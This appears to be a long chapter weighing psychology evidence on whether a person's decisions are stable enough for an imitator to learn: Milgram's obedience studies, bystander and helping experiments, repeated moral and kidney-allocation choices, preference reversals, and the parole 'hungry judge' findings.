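The features an imitator should look for in a new situation depend on why people obeyed. Milgram's explanation was that a person facing an authority can enter an "agentic state", in which he sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. If he was right, the imitator should check whether an authority is present and seems to have taken over the responsibility.

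The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose "engaged followership" instead. They think the teachers identified with science and with the experimenter, and continued despite their reservations because they believed they were doing something worthwhile. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) argues against the agentic state by pointing out that teachers plainly noticed the learner's suffering and were troubled by it. In interviews after the sessions, 11 of 46 subjects said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important.

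Birney and colleagues tested the idea online with 198 postgraduates, who were asked to choose an insulting adjective for each of 30 groups of people. The groups began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task became more unpleasant as it went on. Students who thought they were helping neuroscience labelled an average of 22.8 groups before stopping, and those who thought they were helping social science labelled 18.1. A second study found a similar difference, but a third did not.

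The experimenter's polite prompts usually worked, while the fourth, which told the teacher that he had no choice, led to refusal. Followership theorists say that a person who had become an instrument of the experimenter would have responded best to a direct order. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority is already a command, and that the fourth prompt broke an earlier promise that subjects could leave at any time.

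Grzyb and Dolinski also criticise the evidence for engaged followership. In the online task, nobody came to harm and no authority was in the room. Social psychologists who rated experiment 5 judged that a teacher would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. If the theory were right, many teachers should then have refused, but the experiment produced one of the highest rates of obedience. (Grzyb and Dolinski give 62.5%, but that is the figure for experiment 2.)

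When Milgram moved the experiment to an office in industrial Bridgeport, the obedience rate was lower, at 48%. Birney and colleagues cite this as support for their view, since people might identify less with a study in such a place. But the pooled analysis found no reliable effect of the setting, and neither did the Polish study of location and purpose.

Milgram's own evidence also fits poorly with the agentic state. He asked his subjects to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that people made this judgement afterwards, when they may have been blaming themselves for what they had done.

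A simpler explanation is that people found it hard to refuse the experimenter in person. Grzyb and Dolinski report that an average of 54.6% of teachers went to the end in versions where stopping required a direct clash with him, compared with 11.3% where it did not. This fits Sabini and Silver's view that people underestimate their fear of embarrassment, which may also explain why people predict their own behavior so badly. Somebody imagining the experiment thinks about the shocks, but probably not about how awkward it would be to refuse the experimenter.

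To predict what one particular person would do, an imitator needs to know how strongly these influences act on her, and there is little evidence about that. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, Le and Caspar (2026) ordered volunteers to send real, mildly painful shocks. Volunteers who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not. Exploratory analyses linked refusal to how responsible people felt and to their scores on authoritarianism and respect for authority.

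The Polish group also looked for such differences in an online survey of nearly 800 people, and those with more sexist attitudes said they would go further with the shocks. But respondents were predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary version of the experiment, so the survey can't establish who would actually obey.

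## How much helping depends on small circumstances

In Milgram's experiments, an authority pressed people to do harm. The experiments on helping test much slighter influences, such as finding a coin, running a few minutes late, or being with a stranger who sits still. Harman and Doris rely heavily on these experiments because the influences are so slight. Three of them are well known, and they have held up to very different degrees since.

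### A coin in the telephone

In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin arranged for some users of a public telephone to find a dime in the coin return, while others found nothing. A stranger then dropped an armload of papers near each of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 88% of those who found a dime helped pick up the papers, compared with 4% of the others.

For groups of similar size, that gap of 84 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about .84, twice the largest effect in Funder and Ozer's table of classic experiments. An effect that large should also be easy to replicate, since a study with only ten people in each group would detect it about 98% of the time.

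*The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) described Isen and Levin's result as socially important "if replicated". *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) had already reported two field studies of whether an unearned reward makes people more helpful, and neither supported the idea. In those studies somebody asked for help, whereas Isen and Levin's stranger only dropped the papers, so the studies were more a test of the general claim than a repeat of the original experiment.

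In a different experiment, reported in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1975), Levin and Isen found that people who had found a dime were more likely to mail a letter that somebody seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark's *Dimes and Helping* (1976), a better-known failed replication, found no such effect. This result is direct evidence against the 1975 study but only indirect evidence against the 1972 study, because a lost letter has no owner present to see whether anyone helps.

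Many other studies of mood and helping found a pattern similar to the one in the 1972 study, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. A Macmillan psychology textbook calls the link between happiness and helping "one of the most consistent findings in all of psychology". Bad moods have sometimes made people more helpful and sometimes less. If good moods make people somewhat more helpful, finding a coin might too, but there is little reason to believe that it raises the share of people who help from 4% to 88%.

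### Students on their way to a talk

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, after leaving out four who became suspicious and three whose sessions went wrong. Each student prepared a short talk to record in the building next door. Before they walked over, an assistant told some students that they were late, some that the people next door were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

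Darley and Batson reported percentages, which correspond to these numbers of students:

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Ready now | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The middle group is the largest because the researchers made an error when they assigned students to groups. The other two groups are so small that the result is fragile. If hurry made no difference, a gap as unlikely as the one between the first and last rows would occur about 4 times in 100. If one more of the late students had stopped, the figure would have been about 14 in 100. The true rate of helping among late students could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. So the experiment gives some evidence that hurry reduces helping, but little evidence of how much.

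Darley and Batson also varied the topic of the talk. Some students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man whom robbers have left half dead, and the rest on suitable jobs for seminary graduates. Ten of the 19 students assigned the parable (53%) helped, compared with 6 of the 21 others (29%). Because this difference could easily be due to chance, Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping. But they had only about 20 students in each group, and would have needed about 60 to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Their data are therefore as consistent with a large effect of the parable as with no effect.

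It is also unclear whether the late students were responding to a circumstance or to the situation. They had agreed to help the experimenter, who was depending on them to be somewhere, and Darley and Batson write that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they didn't stop. Some of the students who passed by seemed anxious afterwards, as people might be after choosing between two obligations. Doris points out that others had apparently not noticed that the man might need help. Lateness was part of the situation if it gave a student a competing reason, but a circumstance if it only narrowed his attention, since the man's need was the same either way.

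None of the researchers' measures of religious outlook predicted whether a student helped, but some were related to how he helped. If a student stopped, the man told him that he had just taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Some helpers refused to leave him anyway, or insisted on taking him for coffee. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to do this (r = .63), and those who treated religion as an open search for meaning were less likely to (r = −.54). Darley and Batson suggest that people decide whether to help in an instant, so that decision depends on the situation, while how they help can depend on their character. If so, an imitator might learn how someone helps more easily than whether she will help. But only 16 students helped, and the researchers looked at several measures, so these correlations are weak evidence at best.

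### A stranger who does nothing

In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a loud crash and a woman's scream from the next room, as if a bookcase had fallen on her, followed by cries of pain. Of the participants who were alone, 70% did something to help, compared with 7% of those who shared the room with a stranger who didn't react.

*Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a related experiment that Latané and John Darley had published the year before. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and one of the speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The more people a student believed were listening, the longer she took to report it. The students couldn't find out how the others were reacting, so they couldn't have been misled by the others' calm. Latané and Darley thought that each student felt less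 responsible because somebody else might act.

The research on bystanders has held up much better than the coin finding. Barleben and O'Mahony report that a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida found that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations.

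By a common conversion, an effect of 0.35 means that if 75% of people help when alone, about 61% help when others are present. The gap between 70% and 7% is about 1.9 on the same scale, more than five times as large. Part of the difference is probably because the stranger in that experiment was an actor who deliberately did nothing. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the other bystanders were ordinary participants who were free to react.

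The effect was also weaker in emergencies that people saw as dangerous. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Fischer's team asked 86 people to watch a video of strangers meeting, which they believed was live. When the danger looked low, 50% of people helped if they were alone and 6% if they sat beside a passive bystander. When it looked high, the figures were 44% and 40%. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 21 people, but the passive bystander seems to have mattered much less when the danger looked high.

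In their 2011 analysis, Fischer and colleagues reported that the bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, and that bystanders had no negative effect on helping in certain ones. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* overstates this finding when it describes the analysis as showing that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in.

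### Why somebody usually steps in

Richard Philpot and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of aggression in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, which seems at first to contradict the laboratory findings.

That figure is the chance that a victim gets help from anyone, whereas the bystander effect concerns the chance that one particular person helps. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, independently of the others, then:

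P(at least one helps) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A victim can be more likely to get help from a crowd than from a lone bystander, even if each person in the crowd is much less likely to act. If 16 bystanders each independently have a 7% chance of helping, as people had beside Latané and Rodin's passive stranger, the chance that somebody helps is 1 − .93^16, or 69%. That is almost the same as for a lone bystander with a 70% chance of helping. If each of the 16 has a 14% chance, somebody helps 91% of the time.

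The recordings showed an average of 16.29 bystanders, of whom 3.76, or about 23%, intervened. An imitator of a single bystander would need this figure rather than the higher rate at which at least one person helped. If each of 16 bystanders independently had a 23% chance of intervening, at least one would help about 98% of the time. The observed rate is lower, presumably because crowds differ in size and people's decisions affect one another.

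*A golden age of behavioural social psychology*, a later review of research on filmed behaviour, reports that intervention was unrelated to how dangerous an incident was, but people were more likely to intervene if they had a social relationship with those involved. The finding on danger is compatible with Fischer and colleagues' finding that danger changes how much other people's presence matters. Street aggression is also nearly always somewhat dangerous and easy to recognise, so the recordings include few cases like a crash behind a closed door.

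### What replication rates say about older studies

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a general estimate of how often published findings hold up. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this measure, 49.3% of papers replicated. A paper with several tested claims counted as a fraction, so two successes out of four counted as half. Counting each of the 274 claims separately gives 55.1%.

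Twelve other ways of judging success gave rates between 28.6% and 74.8%, so "about half" depends partly on the definition of success. The median correlation also shrank, from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was bound to happen, because the team repeated only positive results, which are more likely than others to be partly due to luck.

The sample began some forty years after the experiments on coins, hurry and bystanders described here, so it included none of them. The project covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and which replications went ahead depended on whether researchers had the means to do them. The 49.3% figure therefore can't be taken as the chance that the seminary study is right.

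The project does help explain one weakness of the older studies. With ten people in each group, if one person helps in the first group, at least seven must help in the second for the difference to pass the usual 5% test. Such a small study can find a significant result only if the observed gap is very large, so if journals prefer significant results, the published gaps will on average be too large. This probably applies to the study of seminary students. It applies less to the bystander effect, which was estimated from thousands of people, although if researchers left disappointing results unpublished, the true average is smaller than 0.35.

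### Informative and arbitrary circumstances

A circumstance is informative if it gives a person a reason to believe something different about the case, and arbitrary otherwise. When someone hears a crash next door and doesn't know whether it is serious, a stranger's calm is informative because it is evidence that the crash isn't serious. A coin found in a telephone is arbitrary because it is irrelevant to whether anyone needs help.

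An example with invented numbers shows how much an informative circumstance can change a decision. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the crash is an emergency, and a stranger is five times as likely to stay calm when nothing is wrong as when something is. If the stranger stays calm, Bayes' rule lowers the odds of an emergency from 7:3 to 7:15, a chance of about 32%. If she acts whenever an emergency is more likely than not, she will help when alone but not beside the calm stranger. If the sounds had left her 98% sure, the stranger's calm would lower her estimate only to 91%, and she would help either way.

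Her rule stays the same, and it reproduces the pattern in Fischer's experiment, where the passive bystander made a difference when the danger looked low and hardly any when it looked high. On this account, the stranger is part of the situation, like the defiant peers in Milgram's experiment, so the bystander effect is compatible with claim (b). Diffusion of responsibility is also compatible with it, because a person has less reason to think her own call is needed if others are likely to call for help.

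Information probably isn't the whole explanation. People may give a stranger's calm much more weight than it deserves or, as Sabini and Silver think, hold back because they are afraid of embarrassing themselves. A study could help separate these explanations by putting the participant beside a stranger who plainly can't hear the crash. The stranger's calm would then carry no information, so if people still hesitated, there would have to be another reason.

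The evidence is much weaker for clearly arbitrary circumstances. The dime's effect is implausibly large, and attempts to find similar effects failed. The topic of the seminary students' talk had an uncertain effect, and their hurry was partly a matter of keeping a promise. Barleben and O'Mahony describe another possible example, a 2005 experiment with supporters of the football club Manchester United. Supporters who had just written about their love of the team were more likely to help an injured jogger in its shirt than one in a plain shirt or the shirt of its rival Liverpool. Other supporters, whom the researchers had prompted to think of themselves as football fans in general, helped a jogger in a Liverpool shirt as readily as one in a Manchester United shirt.

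What someone was thinking about a few minutes earlier has no bearing on whether a jogger is hurt, so its influence on helping is as arbitrary as that of finding a coin. But the two groups of supporters took part in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. Good mood remains the most plausible arbitrary influence on helping, and its effect is probably far smaller than the 84-percentage-point difference in the phone-booth study.

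The best-supported finding about helping is thus also the one that least weakens the idea of a fixed policy. To use this finding, an imitator has to know who else was present when a person acted and how those others were behaving.

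## Whether people give the same answer twice

Judgements are easier to test for consistency than obedience or helping, because researchers can ask someone the same question several times, although she may notice the repetition. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

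### The same kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two online studies with up to ten sessions each, spread over two weeks. In every session, people made 60 choices between two fictional patients. The second study described each patient by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeats harder to spot. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

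They defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of her answers that match the answer she gave more often. Someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 sessions is 80% stable, so her rate of changed answers is 20%. The lowest possible stability is 50%. In the second study, the six repeated pairs gave these results:

| Pair | How all the choices divided | Average stability | Chance that two answers by one person differ |
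|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 99.2% to 0.8% | 99.0% | 2% |
| Clear 2 | 99.7% to 0.3% | 99.6% | 1% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% to 0.5% | 99.4% | 1% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% to 36.8% | 85.8% | 20% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% to 47.1% | 86.4% | 19% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% to 28.1% | 87.9% | 17% |

In the last column, stability is taken to be the probability p that a person gives her usual answer, so two of her answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Because p varies from person to person, the average of this probability over people is 2m(1 − m) − 2s², where m is the average stability and s its standard deviation. For the second controversial pair, that is 2 × .864 × .136 − 2 × .144², or 19%.

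In the first study, the researchers expected three pairs to divide people, but only one did, and people gave their usual answer to it 89.7% of the time. So people departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time in controversial cases (the paper's abstract gives 10–18%) and at most 1% of the time in clear ones.

People varied widely around these averages. On the controversial pairs, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. The measure also slightly overstates stability. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would score about 59% on average, because the more frequent side would count as their usual answer.

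Even so, on the controversial pairs, people disagreed with one another much more than they changed their own answers. In the second pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but is obese, has no dependants and has waited 3 years. The choices split almost evenly. If each person had been as undecided as the group, average stability would have been about 59%, far below the actual 86.4%.

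### Why the answers changed

Slips of the mouse explain little of the change in people's answers. In the second study, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let people go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of the repeated choices. People don't seem to have been rushing either. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer than the others (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the second pair). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the clear pairs differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs.

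The best predictor was how close the two patients were in the person's own eyes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this with a version of the logit rule:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = the sum, over all features, of w × (A's value − B's value)

Here w is the weight the person gives to a feature, and the right-hand side is the gap between the patients' total scores. The researchers estimated each person's weights from her choices, rescaled them so that everyone's had the same overall size, and calculated the gap for each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, the size of the gap had a correlation of .43 with stability.

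Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. They also varied the difficulty of the six repeated pairs. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In the hardest, four favoured each patient. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the features conflicted more.

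Keswani and colleagues found that changes were more common when a person found a pair difficult, when her choices seemed to depend on many features, and when she took longer to answer. They conclude that instability isn't just random noise. But under the logit rule, chance alone would produce more changes in close cases, so the link with difficulty doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

Their measure of difficulty may also be partly circular. A person who answers erratically gets small estimated weights, and small weights make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling, so their correlation of .43 is the better evidence that close cases in particular are unstable. The link with the number of features has a similar weakness, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers tends to give some weight to features the person ignores.

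### Whether the person's rule changes as well

A person could keep the same weights and waver only in close cases, or her weights could change. To find out which, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session of each person's choices. They then checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient across all possible pairs.

In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. When the researchers generated choices from an invented rule that never varied, models trained on separate sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers take the nine-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But models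 would also agree less than 88.6% of the time if people kept the same weights and wavered in close cases.

People resemble themselves more than the gap of about six points between "same person" and "different people" suggests. The models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, up to 600 choices, while the models of the same person learned from one session each. Models trained on fewer choices are less accurate and so agree less, which lowers the "same person" figure. This makes the small gap less worrying for anyone who wants to imitate an individual.

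Better evidence of real change is that, in the larger study, models of the same person agreed less the further apart the two sessions were. If people had only been wavering around fixed weights, a longer gap would have made no difference. The correlation was weak (−.12), but the sessions were only days apart, and people's views might shift more over years.

The people who changed most were also the hardest to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by how stable their answers were and how stable the models of their choices were. A neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can predict answers that vary at random. But in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group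 also grew with the number of choices since training, which suggests that a record of these people's choices goes out of date as well as being noisy.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people give the same answers to sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five. They asked 288 people to rate six such acts on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), and asked again 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed. The two ratings of a dilemma correlated at .66 on average. Boerstler and colleagues later built on this work.

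About half of the ratings moved by at least one point. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, so that someone who had said the agent should kill the one person now said he shouldn't, or the reverse. Another 5 or 6% moved onto the midpoint and about as many moved off it, so roughly a quarter of the verdicts switched among "should", "shouldn't" and the midpoint within a week. The reversals came from many people. Of the 288, 46% never reversed a verdict, compared with the roughly 40% expected if everyone had been equally likely to reverse.

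If someone changes their mind after reflection, an imitator should follow the new view. To test whether reversals were considered changes of this kind, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the same people a third time, after another week. Considered changes should last, but the odds of a reversal in the third round were about five times as high for people who had reversed a verdict between the first two. Only 16% of people said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Reversals were not clearly more common among people who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking.

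A person with constant probabilities would produce the same pattern. If her first two answers differ, she was equally likely to give them in either order, so the chance that her third answer differs from her second is exactly one half, whatever her probabilities are. If she answers one way 90% of the time and her first two answers were the same, the chance that her third differs is only 11%. So the results look much more like wavering than like changes of mind.

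Changed answers might also be measurement error, meaning that people hold steady views which the questionnaire records badly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong can't rule this out, since people may not take online dilemmas as seriously as real ones. But they point out that researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to classify someone as a utilitarian (a person who judges acts by their results), and that about one person in seven would switch sides within a week. Dilemmas also don't seem unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with two standard questionnaires about moral values and found similar stability on all three of its measures.

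Helzer and colleagues (2017) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*. They questioned 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart, and each person's average answer over five dilemmas correlated at .66 between sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same correlation, but Helzer's figure is for an average of five answers, which is normally steadier than a single answer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, single answers in Helzer's study may have correlated as low as .28.

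In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, Helzer and colleagues asked for 32 judgements across eight contexts known to make people more or less willing to sacrifice one person for several. The contexts changed the answers, but people kept their places relative to one another, and totals over many judgements were almost perfectly consistent. Epstein described the same pattern for everyday behaviour, and here too the totals are a much weaker guide to any single answer.

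### Bets and medical triage

For more than seventy years, economists have asked people the same questions about risk more than once. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) had people make the same 100 choices between risky options on two occasions, and used the answers to compare theories of choice. To allow for contradictory answers, they added a random error to the value of each option, as random utility models do.

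In the same year, David Harless and Colin Camerer proposed a simpler account, in which people make mistakes at the same rate on every question. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden showed in 1998 that this is usually inadequate, because the error rate depends on the question. The Zurich students fit this finding, since they chose more consistently when the lotteries differed more in value.

The Zurich students chose the same lottery all four times in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, one or two of the four answers differed from the usual one, so between 5% and 10% of all their answers did. The rate in the second kidney study was similar, at 7% over all six repeated pairs, even though the questions were very different and the kidney choices ran over two weeks, while the students answered within a single experiment. So a good deal of inconsistency may arise without any change of day or mood.

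The people who decided about kidneys were members of the public, and Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or patients might have been either more or less stable. The triage studies suggest that training doesn't remove the inconsistency. Medical trainees in Ghana gave a repeated case the same level of urgency 74% of the time. If each case had been a choice between two neighbouring levels, that rate would mean they gave their usual answer about 85% of the time, much as the public did on the controversial kidney pairs.

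The Norwegian nurses who rated sick children twice, nine months apart, seem to have been steadier. The unexplained variance in their ratings was 0.139, so the difference between two ratings of one case by the same nurse would have a standard deviation of at most about half a level (the square root of 2 × 0.139). These nurses worked from set thresholds, so a professional's consistency may come partly from her checklist, in which case it would not carry over to cases the checklist doesn't cover.

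### The same question in another form

All of these studies tried to keep the question the same, but in everyday life the same choice comes up in many forms. In *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) tested whether the form affects the answer. They compared killing one person directly and violently to save 100 with killing one person indirectly to save five.

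One method was to ask people which of two acts was more morally right. Another, called matching, was to leave out one of the numbers and ask people to fill it in so that the two acts were equally right. If someone writes that direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as indirect killing that saves five, this implies that she thinks killing directly to save 100 is better than killing indirectly to save five.

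In one experiment, 134 undergraduates answered both kinds of question about two weeks apart. They favoured direct killing to save 100 in 53% of the pairs of dilemmas when they chose or gave ratings, but their answers implied that preference in 86% when they filled in numbers. The two methods must therefore have given opposite results in at least a third of the pairs, on average. Random wavering doesn't explain such a difference, since it would shift answers in both directions and mostly cancel out.

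Some of the gap may come from people who think that no number of lives could justify a violent killing. They can say so when given a choice, but in the matching task they have to write a number, and any number below 100 counts as approval. Even if this explains much of the result, an imitator that learned from one kind of answer would mispredict the other.

Landy and colleagues also found that people who saw only one kind of act rated indirect killing as more acceptable than direct killing (1.32 against 0.13), while those who saw both on one page rated them almost equally (0.50 and 0.59). Seeing both acts lets people compare 100 lives with five, so the difference may be a reasonable response to the extra information. Filling in a number gives people no new facts about the dilemma, so its effect on their answers is better evidence against claim (b), that a person's probabilities stay the same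 whatever the circumstances.

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies of this kind with 719 people and conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, depending on the task. The effect also occurs in judgements that don't involve killing. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, had people compare more effective treatments with treatments that gave patients a better quality of life, and found that people gave more priority to effectiveness when they matched numbers than when they chose or rated. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, found similar reversals in how much punishment people thought a negligent act deserved.

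People try to remove contradictions they can see. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs, though the average gap was only about one point. When they judged the cases again, they removed the difference completely in 46% of the inconsistent pairs, left it unchanged in 30% and widened it in 7%.

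Seeing both cases on one screen raised the share of contradictions that people removed, from 38% to 52%. The second round took place in the same short session, so nobody knows whether the corrected answers would last. People may also have wanted to look consistent to the researchers. Still, the experiment suggests that people would often revise their first answers, so an imitator trained on those answers may copy judgements that they would reject on a second look.

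### What this leaves of a fixed policy

Claim (a), that a person does the same thing every time in the same situation, is nearly true in clear cases but false in close ones. Claim (b) fits people's answers better when the same question is repeated, because most of the changes in those answers look like the result of constant probabilities, apart from a slight drift over days. It fits much less well when the form of the question changes but nothing relevant to the answer does.

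Boerstler and colleagues note that people's answers are least stable when the considerations are nearly balanced, and that these answers are also the most informative about where someone draws the line. A person's own weights matter most in these cases. If the answer is obvious, most people would give it, and an imitator hardly needs to know whom it is imitating.

Repeating a question helps identify a person's usual answer, but how much it helps depends on how evenly her answers are split. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, a single answer differs from it 14% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers differs only 5% of the time. If she gives it 60% of the time, the error rate is 40% for one answer, 35% for the majority of three, and still 15% for the majority of 25, and few records contain 25 answers to the same hard question.

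The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak remarked in 1959 that one could interpret every inconsistent choice as a case of indifference. If so, the inconsistency matters little for bets, where the person choosing is the one who gains or loses. Boerstler and colleagues argue that in moral cases the choice still matters to the two patients, even if the person deciding is indifferent.

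For a new case, an imitator has no earlier answers to count, but it can use the person's weights to estimate how close the case is, and so how likely she is to change her answer. The estimate will be rough, since the correlation was .43 even for cases much like those on record. Disagreement among other people also suggests that she may be inconsistent, since the kidney pairs that divided the group were the ones on which individuals contradicted themselves. The imitator can't learn from either method which answer she would settle on, and in the closest cases there may be no such answer.

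## Whether fatigue, hunger and mood change decisions

When researchers repeat a question exactly, most of the changes in people's answers look like chance variation around steady probabilities. Fatigue, hunger and mood could change those probabilities, including for people who make decisions for a living. The most famous evidence that they matter comes from parole hearings in Israel.

### Parole hearings and meal breaks

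*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Most were on parole, and the rest were on smaller requests, such as a move to another prison. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the meal, the rate returned to about 65%.

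A prisoner's place in the queue has no bearing on whether he should go free, so the pattern looks like strong evidence against claim (b), that a person's probabilities stay the same whatever the circumstances. The pattern also appears in individual judges, each of whom the researchers observed many times. All eight granted more requests in the first three cases of a session than in the last three. Board members seem not to have noticed. Of 16 who answered a survey, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference, and one thought prisoners' chances improved during a session.

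The fall to nearly zero depends on the last few cases of each session. The published graph uses the first 95% of cases. With only the first 80%, the drop is about 45 percentage points.

Judges took 7.4 minutes on average to grant a request and 5.2 to refuse one, and their written refusals were about half as long. Danziger and colleagues suggested that refusing is the easier decision, because it leaves things as they are, and that judges turn to it as they tire. But they did not measure the judges' tiredness. People often call the result the "hungry judge effect", but the judges always ate during their breaks, so the study can't separate the effect of food from that of rest.

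### Two objections and a second set of rulings

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that Danziger and colleagues' conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to when the judges eat. They collected data on 227 further decisions and interviewed people who took part in the hearings. According to Glöckner's (2016) summary in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually went last within a session, and that judges sometimes tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took account of lawyers, but Glöckner notes that they didn't report whether it was as steep.

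Glöckner's own objection starts from the fact that refusals are quicker. He simulated a perfectly consistent judge who hears 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserve a favourable ruling. Favourable cases take her 7.4 minutes on average and the others 5.2. She works in sessions of an hour, and if she can see that the next case would run over, she leaves it until after the break. With 15 minutes left, she will start almost any case. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the others. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is then

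(.36 × .12) / (.36 × .12 + .64 × .46) = .13

so her rate falls steeply towards the end of a session although she never tires. The long cases she puts off come first in the next session, which raises the rate there to about 45%.

This can't explain everything. The real rate after a break was 65%, and it was also high first thing in the morning, when no cases could have been carried over from an earlier session. The simulation also assumes that the judge can guess how long the next case will take, but the real judges received the details only when the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed that foresight, a decline of only about 15 points remained, and it came from leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session. He estimates that scheduling could account for 15 to 45 points of the drop.

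New data from the same parole system support a smaller effect. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, examined 804 parole rulings by nine judges from 2005, 2006 and 2008. With the last cases of each session included, the parole rate fell from 60% to about 30% over a session. By Glöckner's conversion, that is a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with nearly 2 in the original study.

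Meier and colleagues also tested both objections. The decline did not depend on whether a prisoner had a lawyer, and they found little evidence that it arose because judges aimed for a certain session length. The two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because the original study counted a decision to review the case later as a refusal, while the new one leaves out cases that judges postponed for administrative reasons.

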